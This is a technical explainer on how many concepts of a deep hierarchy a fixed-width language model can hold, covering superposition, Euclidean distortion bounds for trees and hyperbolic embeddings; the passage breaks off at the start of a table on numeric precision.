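# How many concepts of a deep hierarchy can a fixed-width language model hold?

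## What does it mean for a model to hold a hierarchy of concepts?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. Each layer of the network computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. The number of coordinates in this vector is the model's width, d. Designers fix the width before training, and it is the same for every token. Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, has a width of 2,048. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) compares this model with simpler word vectors of the same width.

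People sort what they know into far more than 2,048 concepts, and these concepts form a hierarchy in which a terrier is a dog, a dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. How many of them fit into a vector of fixed width depends on what the vector is required to do. Researchers set at least three different requirements, and the number that fit varies widely among them.

### Features as directions

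A feature is a property of the input that the model represents: that the text is a question, say, or that it is about dogs. In the linear picture, which most work on this subject assumes, each feature i has its own direction vᵢ in the space of activation vectors, and the vector for a given text is a weighted sum of these directions,

x = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i in that text and is zero when the feature is absent. To read a feature back, one takes the inner product of x with a fixed probe vector pᵢ. This is a linear readout, and a threshold on the result turns it into a yes or a no. Written out, the readout is

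pᵢ·x = zᵢ(pᵢ·vᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(pᵢ·vⱼ), with the sum over all j other than i.

The term with zᵢ is the signal. The sum is the interference, the error that other active features cause in the reading of feature i.

The formula requires each probe to be at right angles to the directions of the *other* features, but the feature directions need not be at right angles to one another. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give an example in which the directions for "cat" and "happy" lean towards each other and two well-chosen probes still read both without error. Perfect readout of every feature becomes impossible once features outnumber coordinates. It would require the table of all products pᵢ·vⱼ to be the identity matrix with m rows, which has rank m, but vectors with d coordinates can only produce a table of rank d or less, so some interference has to remain.

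Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly. A plane is enough to show how this can work, though the overlap there is large. Three arrows of length 1, drawn from one point at 120° to one another, can stand for "is a question", "is in French" and "is about dogs". The inner product of any two is −1/2. If a text is a question and nothing else, its vector is the "question" arrow, and probing along the three arrows gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU (a standard non-linear step in neural networks) sets the negative values to zero, so two dimensions can represent any one of the three features without error. For a question in French, only the two correct features show up, each at half strength (1 − 1/2 = 1/2). For a question in French about dogs, the three arrows add up to zero, which is also the vector of a text with none of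 these features, so no decoder can tell the two texts apart. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point this out for the same arrangement in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The scheme works well only if the features seldom occur together.

The present form of this picture comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. With five features, two dimensions and inputs in which every feature was usually present, the trained networks kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. When the features were equally important and each was present in only 5% of inputs, the networks represented all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues credited the idea to earlier work on words with several senses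 and to compressed sensing, the mathematics of rebuilding a sparse signal from few measurements. They added a setting where the experimenter makes the features and can therefore check whether superposition is present.

Later theory describes how the toy model behaves with large numbers of features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds a critical width above which every feature gets a direction of appreciable length, while below it only some do. Above the critical width, the error is inversely proportional to the width and grows roughly with the square of the number of active features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) had already measured nearly the same dependence on width in trained toy models.

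Researchers disagree about how closely real language models resemble the toy model, and much of the argument is about neurons, the individual units inside a layer. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic examples of neurons with several unrelated jobs, and estimates that in one modern model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron, taken separately) have one main job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output and found one neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Neither result shows how many concepts share the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer and to which all those neurons add their output. This is the activation vector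 whose capacity is in question here. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that compression of the superposition type is likely in the residual stream, where the need for it is greatest, but unlikely in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

### A small tree and a large one

A concept hierarchy is a rooted tree whose nodes are concepts and whose edges lead from a general concept to a more specific one. This one has seven nodes:

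```
animal
├── mammal
│   ├── dog
│   └── cat
└── bird
    ├── owl
    └── duck
```

Its branching factor b, the number of children of each node that has any, is 2. Its depth h, the number of edges from the root to the most specific concepts, is also 2. The tree distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the path between them, so dog is 2 from cat and 4 from owl.

A regular tree of this kind has 1 + b + b² + … + bʰ = (bʰ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1) nodes. With b = 10 and h = 6, that is 1,111,111 concepts, or about 540 for every coordinate of a vector of width 2,048. Nobody knows the true number for any model, but a million is plausible, since hierarchies can extend down to individual people and places. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) includes cases such as Babe Ruth under baseball player. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information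 even about people with a modest public presence, whose names presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens.

Real hierarchies are also less tidy than this. In WordNet, a hand-built database that links English nouns by the relation "is a", a noun can have several parents. To get a tree, Nava and Wyart had to keep only the parent that gave each word the longest chain to the root. Their main quantitative tests then used binary trees of depth 3, which have fifteen nodes, because deeper ones were too scarce to sample reliably.

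When a concept in a hierarchy is active, its ancestors are also active. A text about a dog is about a mammal and an animal too, so a single specific topic activates h + 1 concepts at once, three in the small tree and seven in the large one. In the simplest toy models, features are active independently of one another, which cannot be true of concepts in a hierarchy.

The length of the list matters to people who inspect models for safety. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of features would let an inspector make claims about all of them, such as that no feature related to deception takes part in a given computation, and would reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for. An inspector who has found 50,000 concepts has found most of them if the model represents 60,000, but only 5% if it represents a million. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports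 that the interpretability team at Anthropic, where that work began, has moved over the past year from reverse-engineering whole networks towards research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations directly. Monitoring for one named concept doesn't require the full list, but showing that the model contains nothing else of concern does.

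### Distances, readouts and recovery

One criterion is that the distances between the vectors match the distances between their concepts in the tree. *H-Probes* (2026) looks for this match by giving language models a task on a tree and collecting the activation vectors for the nodes on the path that the model gives as its answer. It reduces these vectors to ten dimensions, then searches for a projection to between two and five dimensions in which straight-line distance reproduces tree distance.

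Another requirement is that each concept have a linear readout that indicates whether the input falls under it. According to Nava and Wyart's summary, Park and colleagues describe such a geometry, in which one direction detects animals and another detects birds.

The most permissive demand is recovery: some procedure, however complicated, can work out the whole set of active concepts from the vector.

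The seven-node tree is big enough to show why these should not be confused with one another. We can draw it on flat paper, so that d = 2, with animal in the middle, mammal to its left and bird to its right. Every edge has length 1, and the three edges that meet at mammal are 120° apart, as are the three that meet at bird. Dog is at the upper left, cat at the lower left, owl at the upper right and duck at the lower right. The distances on paper are close to those in the tree. None is too long, and the worst cases, dog to owl and cat to duck, are 3 instead of 4. Linear readouts with a threshold also work, as long as each text is about one node. A vertical line between mammal and animal separates the mammals from everything else, and a single straight line can isolate each of the four most specific concepts, because they sit at the corners of a rectangle that contains all the other nodes.

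In the linear picture, a text about a dog and a duck is represented by the sum of the two concepts' vectors. Dog and duck lie exactly opposite each other, so the sum is zero. Cat and owl also add up to zero, so a text about them has the same vector. No readout can determine from that vector whether there is a dog, and no decoder can recover the active concepts, even though the distances are as good as before.

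The same drawing shows readouts working without recovery, but only on different inputs, since the readouts succeed on texts with one topic and recovery fails on texts with two. This cannot happen on a single set of inputs, because if every concept has a working readout, running all the readouts recovers the whole set of concepts.

A model can have readouts and recovery without matching the tree's distances. For example, suppose each concept has its own direction in a seven-dimensional space, at right angles to all the others. The vector for a node is the sum of the directions on its path from the root, so the vector for dog is the sum of the directions for animal, mammal and dog. Every direction has length 1 except the one for dog, which has length 100. Suitably scaled probes read every concept exactly, in any mixture of topics. But dog is at distance 100 from mammal and cat is at distance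 1, although both are one edge from mammal in the tree.

Recovery can also hold alone, even in a single dimension. Suppose dog counts as 1, owl 2, cat 4, duck 8, mammal 16, bird 32 and animal 64, and the model stores the sum over all active concepts. Every combination gives a different number, so a decoder that writes the number in binary recovers the full set, even for mixtures. A linear readout on one coordinate can only test whether the number is above or below a threshold. A text about mammals in general gets 80, a text about a dog 81 and a text about a cat 84, so no threshold separates dog from the other two. The edges of the hierarchy also have very different lengths, with 1 from mammal to dog and 32 from animal to bird. The stored number is still a weighted sum of features, as the linear picture requires. Garg and colleagues call this property linear representation and distinguish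 it from linear accessibility, the ability to read the features out linearly, which this example lacks.

It also looks like cheating, because a million concepts would need a number with a million binary digits. This objection is about precision. Shi and colleagues make the general point that finite width limits how many messages a vector can carry only once we specify how finely its coordinates can be told apart.

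So the number of concepts that fit into 2,048 numbers depends on how capacity is measured, and can even depend on the type of decoder. Shi and colleagues analyze two independent, equally frequent features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The best linear fit explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while a decoder with a ReLU explains nearly all of it once they are rare enough. Their survey distinguishes seven quantities that come up in discussions of capacity, including the ratio of features to dimensions, the largest overlap between two directions and the number of distinguishable messages at a given precision.

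Different theorems also apply to each of the three demands. For linear readouts, the width has to grow almost with the square of k, the number of features active at once. For recovery by an unrestricted decoder, growth roughly in proportion to k is enough. The results for distances depend on the shape of the tree and the number of dimensions available to lay it out in, not on k.

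## How well can Euclidean space keep the distances in a tree?

The flat drawing of the seven-node tree keeps the length of every edge and at worst shrinks a distance of 4 to 3. Mathematicians sum up such errors in one number, the distortion. Take a map f that places each node u at a point f(u), and compare the straight-line distance ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ with the tree distance d(u, v) for every pair of nodes. The distortion of f is

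(largest ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / d(u, v)) × (largest d(u, v) / ‖f(u) − f(v)‖),

the worst stretching times the worst shrinking. In the drawing the first factor is 1 and the second is 4/3, so the distortion is 4/3. Enlarging the drawing raises the first factor and lowers the second in the same proportion, so the product stays the same. A distortion of 1 means that every distance is right up to scale.

The distortion of this tree stays above 1 however many dimensions are used. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof for a smaller tree, a root R with three children A, B and C. Each child is 1 from the root, and any two children are 2 apart. The route from A through R to B is therefore as short as the direct one, which in Euclidean space is possible only if R lies on the straight line between A and B. So R is the midpoint of A and B, which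 puts B at 2R − A. The same reasoning puts C at 2R − A, so B and C share a point, although they should be 2 apart. The proof works in any number of dimensions and applies to any tree in which some node has three neighbours, as mammal does here (animal, dog and cat). Every tree that isn't a chain has such a node, so only chains embed exactly.

The unavoidable error at a single branching point is small, though. Three children at 120° to one another are √3 apart instead of 2, which gives a distortion of 2/√3, or about 1.15. If each child has its own perpendicular direction, any two are √2 apart, so the distortion needn't exceed √2, or about 1.41, however many children there are. With enough dimensions, any distortion that has to be greater than √2 is due to the tree's depth.

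### Depth, with as many dimensions as needed

A simple way to embed a deep tree is to assign each edge a unit vector perpendicular to all the others, and to place each node at the sum of the vectors on its path from the root. Two nodes that are m edges apart are then separated by m perpendicular steps of length 1, so by Pythagoras's theorem their distance is √m. Coenen and colleagues call this a Pythagorean embedding. Single edges have the right length, but leaves (nodes without children) on opposite sides of a tree of depth h are √(2h) apart instead of 2h. The distortion is therefore √(2h), which is 6.3 for a depth of 20.

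Weighting the edges differently preserves distances much better. *Metric embeddings* (Krauthgamer, Linial and Magen, 2003) describes a way of embedding a path that the mathematician Jean Bourgain used as a building block for trees. Each node's vector is still a sum over the edges on its path from the root, but edges further back from the node get larger weights, with the kth edge back weighted by √k. In the vector for terrier, the edge from dog to terrier has weight 1, the edge from mammal to dog has weight √2, and the edge from animal to mammal has weight √3.

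If two nodes lie a and b edges below the point where their paths separate, the edges after that point contribute at least (1 + 2 + … + a) + (1 + 2 + … + b) to the squared Euclidean distance between them. This is more than (a + b)²/4, so no distance shrinks to less than half its value in the tree. Single edges are stretched the most, because a step from parent to child adds a new edge of weight 1 and also raises every older weight from √s to √(s + 1). The square of each rise is less than 1/(4s), so the sum of these squares grows only like a quarter of the logarithm of the depth h. The distortion is therefore at most about 2√(1 + (1 + ln h)/4). An exact calculation for a depth of 20 gives 2.6, whatever the branching factor.

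In *The metrical interpretation of superreflexivity in Banach spaces*, Bourgain (1986) proved that every embedding of the complete binary tree of depth h into Euclidean space has distortion at least a constant times √(log h). *Trees and Markov convexity* (Lee, Naor and Peres, 2007) reports a matching upper bound for trees of any shape, which Jiří Matoušek proved in 1999. Every tree with n nodes has an embedding with distortion at most a constant times √(log log n). The bounds match because a complete binary tree of depth h has about 2ʰ⁺¹ nodes, so log log n is close to log h. Both bounds grow very slowly, since √(ln h) is 1.7 for a depth of 20, 2.6 for a depth of 1,000 and 3.7 for a depth of a million.

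Lee and colleagues also identified what makes a tree hard to embed. An infinite tree can be embedded with finite distortion unless it contains copies of complete binary trees of every depth, with one bound on the distortion of all the copies. Distortion therefore grows only when branching repeats at every scale. A hierarchy with a few very long chains is easy to embed, and so is one with a single enormous branching point.

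### Why depth costs anything

*The Euclidean Distortion of Complete Binary Trees* (Linial and Saks, 2003) gives a proof of Bourgain's lower bound that takes little more than a page. The proof extends the argument about three children from single edges to long stretches of path.

Suppose a path runs from u down to v and on to w, with m edges in each half. If the embedding f keeps the path straight and evenly spaced, f(v) is the midpoint and f(w) is at 2f(v) − f(u). But v has a second child, and another node, w′, is m edges below v on that side. If the path from u to w′ is also straight and evenly spaced, f(w′) is the same point as f(w), although w and w′ are 2m apart in the tree. Linial and Saks call the four nodes a fork. An embedding can keep w and w′ apart only by bending at least one of the paths, and the proof limits how much they can bend.

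First, scale the embedding so that no distance is stretched. The distortion is then at least as large as the worst shrinking. Define the bend of the path from u through v to w as

δ = ‖f(u) − 2f(v) + f(w)‖ / 2m,

which is zero when the path is straight and evenly spaced, and let δ′ be the bend on the way to w′. By the triangle inequality, ‖f(w) − f(w′)‖ / 2m is at most δ + δ′. A fork with two small bends therefore has a pair of nodes that are much too close together.

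Next comes a limit on the bends along one path from the root to a leaf. For any three points, the parallelogram identity holds:

‖a − 2b + c‖² + ‖a − c‖² = 2‖a − b‖² + 2‖b − c‖².

Consider all stretches of 2ⁱ edges on the path. Let Bᵢ be the sum of their squared bends, and let Sᵢ be the sum of their squared straight-line lengths, each divided by 4ⁱ. Apply the identity to the start, middle and end of each stretch, divide by 4ⁱ and add up the results. Each stretch of half the length appears on the right at most twice, once as a first half and once as a second half, so

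Bᵢ + Sᵢ ≤ Sᵢ₋₁.

Adding these inequalities for i = 1, 2, 3, … cancels the intermediate S terms and leaves B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + … ≤ S₀. S₀ is the sum of the squared edge lengths, which is at most h because no edge is longer than 1.

So the squared bends on the whole path add up to at most h. Stretches come in about log₂ h lengths, with roughly h stretches of each length except for the longest, so the average squared bend is at most of order 1/log h. We pick a random leaf and a random stretch on the path to it, and we let the second branch of the fork leave the path at the stretch's midpoint. By symmetry, both branches have the same average squared bend. Some fork must then have two bends of order 1/√(log h) or less, and the distance between its lower ends has shrunk by a factor of at least order √(log h).

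This bound is weak in practice once the constants are included. If P is the number of stretches on a path of h edges, the argument gives a distortion of at least ½√(P/h). A path of 20 edges has 54 stretches, which gives a bound of 0.82, but every distortion is already at least 1. The bound passes 1 at a depth of 58 and reaches 2 at a depth of about 262,000, far deeper than any hierarchy of concepts that people use. For realistic depths, the three-children argument gives a stronger bound of 1.15.

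Some machine-learning papers state that trees need much higher distortion. *Robust large-margin learning in hyperbolic space* (Weber, Zaheer and colleagues, 2020) says that a tree with N nodes needs distortion of order log N in Euclidean space of any dimension. *GeoDM* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on condensing training data, gives a lower bound of order √h for trees of depth h. Both papers use these bounds to argue that hyperbolic space suits trees better, but the bounds contradict the theorems of Bourgain and Matoušek. For a binary tree of depth one million, √h is 1,000 and log N is about 690,000, while the reweighted embedding has a distortion below 4.4.

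Any N points, with any distances between them, embed with distortion O(log N), and some sets of points need this much. Linial, Magen and Saks recall this result in *Low distortion euclidean embeddings of trees* and prove that trees need at most O(log log N). Krauthgamer and colleagues name expander graphs as the hard case. These are sparse networks in which every group of nodes has many links to the rest, which makes them very unlike trees. The Pythagorean embedding has distortion of order √h, which is far from the best possible.

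### A handful of dimensions

An embedding that gives every edge its own dimension needs over a million dimensions for the tree with b = 10 and h = 6. A space with a small, fixed number of dimensions doesn't have enough room to keep the leaves as far apart as they are in a large tree. Matoušek (1990), in *Bi-Lipschitz embeddings into low-dimensional Euclidean spaces*, used a volume argument to show this for points that are all equally far from one another, and the argument also applies to complete trees.

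Scale the embedding so that no distance shrinks and none is stretched by more than the distortion D. Any two leaves are at least 2 apart in the tree and therefore in space, so balls of radius 1 around them don't overlap. Every leaf is h edges from the root, which puts it within Dh of the root's point, and all the balls lie inside one ball of radius Dh + 1. A complete tree has bʰ leaves, and the volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius. Comparing volumes gives

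bʰ ≤ (Dh + 1)ᵈ.

With b = 10, h = 20 and D = 2, the left side is 10²⁰ and the right side is 41ᵈ. Twelve dimensions are too few, because 41¹² is about 2 × 10¹⁹, so the tree needs at least 13. The argument doesn't show that 13 are enough.

Solving the inequality for the distortion gives D ≥ (b^(h/d) − 1)/h. In a star, which is a root whose children are all leaves, h is 1 and b is the number of leaves L, so D is at least L^(1/d) − 1. The table shows how fast these lower bounds fall as dimensions are added. A dash marks a value below 1, which adds no information because distortion is always at least 1.

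| Dimensions d | Least D, complete tree, b = 10, h = 6 (10⁶ leaves) | Least D, complete tree, b = 10, h = 12 (10¹² leaves) | L^(1/d) for L = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 167 | 83,333 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 833 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 83 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.3 | 100 |
| 8 | – | 2.6 | 32 |
| 12 | – | – | 10 |
| 40 | – | – | 2.0 |
| 4,096 | – | – | 1.007 |

Any two-dimensional picture of a large hierarchy must get some distances badly wrong. For the tree with a million leaves, the limit on accuracy rules nothing out in eight or more dimensions.

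The last column matters because of a theorem in *Capacity Bounds for Hyperbolic Neural Network Representations of Latent Tree Structures*, by Kratsios, Hong and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2023). The theorem gives a distortion of at least order L^(1/d) for a tree with L leaves, whatever neural network computes the embedding. It assumes that L is greater than 2ᵈ, or equivalently that L^(1/d) is greater than 2. With 10¹² leaves, this assumption holds up to 39 dimensions. At a width of 4,096 it would require more than 10¹²³³ leaves, so the theorem has no bearing on language models of that width. Kratsios and colleagues also trained networks to embed trees of 1,000 to 4,000 nodes in two to eight dimensions, where volume is scarce, and the hyperbolic networks had smaller errors than the Euclidean ones throughout.

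Even there, the theorem as worded covers too many trees. One example is a comb, a long chain of nodes with one leaf hanging from each. Suppose the chain lies along a horizontal line with its nodes 1 apart, and each leaf sits 1 above its node. Neighbouring leaves are then 1 apart in the plane and 3 apart in the tree. No other distance shrinks by a larger factor, and none grows, so the distortion is 3 however many leaves the comb has, while L^(1/2) grows without limit. Lee and colleagues give a new proof of a more general result, that a tree embeds in a finite number of dimensions with bounded distortion if any ball in it can be covered by a bounded number of balls of half the radius. The distortion therefore depends on how many leaves lie close together, not on the number of leaves alone.

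Kratsios and colleagues took their bound from Anupam Gupta's *Embedding tree metrics into low-dimensional Euclidean spaces* (2000), which proves it for stars. Gupta's main result is that any tree with L leaves, even one with edges of different lengths, embeds in d dimensions with distortion of at most L^(1/(d−1)), up to constant and logarithmic factors. Without those factors, the bound for 10¹² leaves in 13 dimensions is about 10.

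The exponent d − 1 leaves a gap between Gupta's bound and the volume bound. The gap is widest in the plane, where Gupta's bound is proportional to L. Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues (2003), in *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees*, narrowed it with a drawing that gives any tree of n nodes and unit edges a distortion of O(√n). The drawing puts the root at the tip of an angle that opens upwards and divides the angle among the subtrees in proportion to their size. It then raises the nodes by slightly different amounts so that neighbours on the same level don't crowd together. Babilon and colleagues reached a lower distortion, of order n^(5/12), for trees made of √n paths of √n edges each, all joined at the root, and proved that no planar drawing of these trees improves on this order. For a million nodes, that is about 316 instead of 1,000, up to constants.

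### Thousands of dimensions

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is the useful theorem for the widths of real models. As Matoušek states it, for every ε > 0 there is a constant C such that any n points in a Euclidean space of any dimension fit into C log n dimensions with distortion at most 1 + ε. The proof projects the points onto a random subspace and shows that, with positive probability, all the distances change by nearly the same factor.

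This gives a two-step construction for a tree with n nodes. The first step embeds the tree in as many dimensions as it needs, with distortion O(√(log log n)). The second projects the result into C log n dimensions, which multiplies the distortion by at most 1 + ε. So d dimensions have room for about e^(d/C) nodes, which means the number of nodes that fit grows exponentially with the width.

An exponential with an unknown constant could still be small at a width of 2,048. A randomized version of the Pythagorean embedding, which Coenen and colleagues call a random branch embedding, makes the constant easy to work out. Each edge gets a random vector instead of a perpendicular one. The vector has d independent Gaussian coordinates, scaled so that its squared length is 1 on average. In a high-dimensional space, such vectors are nearly perpendicular, so they can outnumber the dimensions, as in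 superposition. The difference between two nodes m edges apart is a sum of m independent random vectors. Its squared length has mean m and standard deviation m√(2/d). (Coenen and colleagues mistakenly print a smaller standard deviation.) At a width of 2,048, the standard deviation is m/32, about 3% of the correct value.

A tree with 1,111,111 nodes has about 617 billion pairs, and some of them will be many standard deviations off. A standard estimate for sums of squared Gaussian variables puts the chance that a given squared distance is too large by more than a share ε at no more than

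e^(−d(ε − ln(1 + ε))/2).

For ε = 0.25 and d = 2,048 this is about 1 in 880 billion, and the chance of an equally large error in the other direction is far smaller. The expected number of pairs whose squared distance is off by more than 25% is therefore about 0.7. Since this is less than 1, some choice of the random directions keeps all 617 billion squared distances within 25% of their correct values. The same calculation allows about 1.3 million nodes at a width of 2,048 and about 1.2 trillion at a width of 4,096, so doubling the width roughly squares the number of concepts.

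These figures are for squared distances. To approximate the unsquared distances, one can randomly project the reweighted embedding, which has a distortion of 2.2 for a depth of 6. If the projection changes the embedding's squared distances by up to 25%, it multiplies the distortion by at most √(1.25/0.75), or about 1.29. The tree of 1,111,111 concepts therefore fits into 2,048 numbers with a distortion of less than 3. The tree with b = 10 and h = 20, which has more than 10²⁰ nodes, fits into about 6,800 numbers with a distortion of 3.3.

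So at these widths, the need to preserve distances does not seriously limit the size of a concept hierarchy. But this kind of embedding assigns one point to each concept. The limits are tighter when linear readouts must pick out each concept, or when a text activates several branches at once.

### Which distance should match?

Distortion treats the number of edges between two concepts as the distance their vectors should reproduce, but nothing about a language model requires this. Earlier work on BERT, a language model from Google, had found that *squared* distances between word vectors, after a linear transformation, roughly match distances in the grammatical tree of a sentence. This led Coenen and colleagues to consider the Pythagorean embedding, in which the squared distance between two nodes exactly equals the number of edges between them.

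This embedding puts two concepts at tree distance m a distance √m apart in space. By the usual measure it is one of the worse embeddings, with distortion √(2h), but only because √m isn't proportional to m. It still preserves the order of distances, so if dog is closer to cat than to owl in the tree, it's also closer in space. Squaring the distances in space gives the tree distances, which are enough to recover the whole tree.

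Coenen and colleagues also asked whether an exponent smaller than 2 could work for every tree. Suppose the Euclidean distance raised to the power p equals the tree distance. The children of a root are then on a sphere of radius 1, and any two of them must be 2^(1/p) apart. But among k points on this sphere, at least two are no more than √(2k/(k − 1)) apart, a value that approaches √2 as k grows. For p = 1.5 the required distance is 1.587, but five points can't all be more than 1.581 apart, so this exponent fails for a root with five children. Every p below 2 fails once the root has enough children. For p = 2 the required distance is √2, and any number of children can be this far apart if they lie in perpendicular directions from the root.

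The Pythagorean embedding also follows from the linear picture of features. If the concepts' directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and each concept's vector is the sum of its own direction and its ancestors' directions, then squared distances equal tree distances. A model would not need a separate mechanism to represent distance. But a tree with n nodes has n − 1 edges, which must all be perpendicular, so an exact match takes n − 1 dimensions. A width of 2,048 can hold 2,049 concepts with exact squared distances, or more than a million if errors of 25% are acceptable.

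*H-Probes* instead looks for unsquared distances in projections with two to five dimensions. By the volume bound, any embedding of a complete binary tree of depth 10 in two dimensions has a distortion of at least 3.1. A poor fit could therefore result from projecting to so few dimensions, even if the full activation vector contains the tree.

A third option is to compare only the most specific concepts, the leaves of the tree. If all leaves are at the same depth, the distance between two of them depends only on how far up their lowest shared ancestor is. Dog and cat meet at mammal, one level up, and dog and owl meet at animal, two levels up. Such distances form an ultrametric, meaning that for any three points x, y and z, the distance from x to z is no greater than the larger of the other two distances. Any three points therefore form a triangle whose two longest sides are equal.

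Ultrametrics embed in Euclidean space without distortion, as a Pythagorean embedding with adjusted edge lengths shows. Suppose that leaves that meet j levels up should be at distance Dⱼ, where D₀ = 0 and the distances increase with j. The embedding keeps all edges perpendicular and gives each edge between levels j − 1 and j, counted from the bottom, the squared length (Dⱼ² − Dⱼ₋₁²)/2. The path between two leaves that meet j levels up contains two edges from each of the first j levels, so the squared lengths add up to Dⱼ².

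Setting Dⱼ = 2j reproduces the tree distances between leaves exactly. The squared edge lengths are then 2, 6, 10 and so on from the bottom up. In the seven-node tree, dog and cat are √(2 + 2) = 2 apart, and dog and owl are √(2 + 6 + 6 + 2) = 4 apart. The same construction works at any depth, so the growth of √(log h) in Bourgain's theorem comes entirely from the general concepts, which need their own positions between the leaves. In this embedding, mammal is √2 from dog and √6 from animal, although it is one edge from each in the tree.

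The leaves alone also compress well. A random projection to 2,048 dimensions preserves the distances among a million leaves with distortion below 1.3, compared with just under 3 for the full tree.

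## Would hyperbolic space hold more?

A Euclidean space with few dimensions cannot hold a large tree without distorting its distances. Hyperbolic space has constant negative curvature, and the volume of a ball in it grows exponentially with the radius, much as the number of nodes in a tree grows with depth. Two hyperbolic dimensions are enough to embed any finite tree with distortion arbitrarily close to 1. Researchers have therefore tried hyperbolic space for hierarchies of words, images and genetic sequences, and have built language models on it.

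### The Poincaré disk

The Poincaré disk is a map of the hyperbolic plane, drawn inside a circle of radius 1. Each point is an ordinary pair of numbers, but the distance between two points x and y is

d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²))),

where arcosh is the inverse of the function cosh t = (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/2. Near the rim the denominator is close to zero, so a tiny step on the map covers a long distance. A point at r on the map is ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) from the centre, which is 2.9 for r = 0.9, 5.3 for r = 0.99 and 7.6 for r = 0.999. The rim itself is infinitely far away.

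A circle of hyperbolic radius R has an area of 2π(cosh R − 1). For R = 10 this is about 69,000, compared with 314 in the flat plane, and each further unit of radius multiplies it by about 2.7. Every node has as much space around it as the root has, even the nodes that look cramped near the rim of the map, because a reflection of the hyperbolic plane can move any point of the disk to the centre without changing any distances.

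Trees fit hyperbolic space well for a second reason. In a tree, the shortest path between two siblings runs through their parent. De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, point out that the hyperbolic plane comes close to this when distances are large. Suppose a parent is at the centre and its two children are at distance R from it, in directions at right angles to each other. In the flat plane, the direct route between the children is always 71% as long as the route through the parent. In the hyperbolic plane, the direct route is 1.51 long and the route through the parent is 2 for R = 1. These lengths are 9.31 and 10 for R = 5, and 19.31 and 20 for R = 10. For large R, the direct route is shorter by about −2 ln sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the children, an amount that doesn't depend on R.

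A distortion of exactly 1 is still impossible in hyperbolic space. The argument about a root with three children relies only on the fact that a straight path can be continued in just one way, which is also true there. But we can bring the distortion as close to 1 as we like by making the edges longer.

### Sarkar's construction

Sarkar (2011), in *Low Distortion Delaunay Embedding of Trees in Hyperbolic Plane*, turned these properties into a way of drawing any tree. In De Sa and colleagues' version for the Poincaré disk, the steps are:

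1. Choose a length τ for all edges and put the root at the centre.
2. Space the root's children evenly on the circle of hyperbolic radius τ around it. On the map, this circle has radius (e^τ − 1)/(e^τ + 1).
3. Pick a child and apply the reflection that moves it to the centre. Its parent is now somewhere on the circle of radius τ.
4. Divide this circle evenly, starting from the parent, and put the child's own children at the other positions. Then undo the reflection.
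5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every node that has children.

The procedure visits each node once and needs no training.

The claim that the branches stay apart needs an argument. A straight line in the flat plane fills 180° of an observer's view at any distance, but in the hyperbolic plane it fills a narrower angle the farther away it is. Seen from a distance q, it extends to an angle α on either side of its nearest point, where tan(α/2) = e^(−q). Sarkar applies this to the perpendicular bisector of an edge. Seen from either end of the edge, the whole bisector lies within an angle α of the edge if the edge length τ is at least −2 ln tan(α/2).

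Suppose each node has ten children. Counting its parent, it has 11 neighbours, in directions 32.7° apart, so α can be 16.4° and τ must be at least 3.9. The 11 midlines around each node then don't meet, and a child's descendants all stay behind its midline. For each concept, a single straight line therefore separates it and its descendants from the rest of the tree.

Every edge has length τ, so two nodes that are m edges apart in the tree are at most mτ apart in the hyperbolic plane. The direct route between them can be shorter because it cuts the corner at each of the m − 1 nodes in between. Each cut shortens the route by at most some amount ν, which depends on the angles between neighbouring branches but not on τ. The distance is therefore at least mτ − (m − 1)ν, which is more than m(τ − ν). This keeps the distortion below τ/(τ − ν), which equals 1 + ε when τ = ν(1 + ε)/ε.

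Enlarging a drawing of a tree doesn't change its distortion in the flat plane, but it reduces distortion in the hyperbolic plane, because the edges get longer while the distance saved by shortcuts between branches stays bounded.

### Running out of digits

De Sa and colleagues give a formula for the edge length. If no node has more than D neighbours, then

τ = ((1 + ε)/ε) · 2 ln(2D/π)

is enough for a distortion of 1 + ε. For ten children per node, D is 11, so τ is 7.8 for a distortion of 2 and 42.8 for a distortion of 1.1. In the tree with b = 10 and h = 6, the farthest leaves are then almost 47 from the centre at the lower of these two settings, and on the map they are about 10⁻²⁰ from the rim.

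Computers store such coordinates with a limited number of significant bits. With p bits, the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻ᵖ, and a point at that position on an axis is at a hyperbolic distance of about (p + 1) ln 2 from the centre. Any point farther out along the axis rounds either to this one or to the rim. The table shows how many levels of the tree fit along an axis when each edge has length 7.8.

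| Number format | Significant bits | Greatest distance from the centre | Levels below the root |
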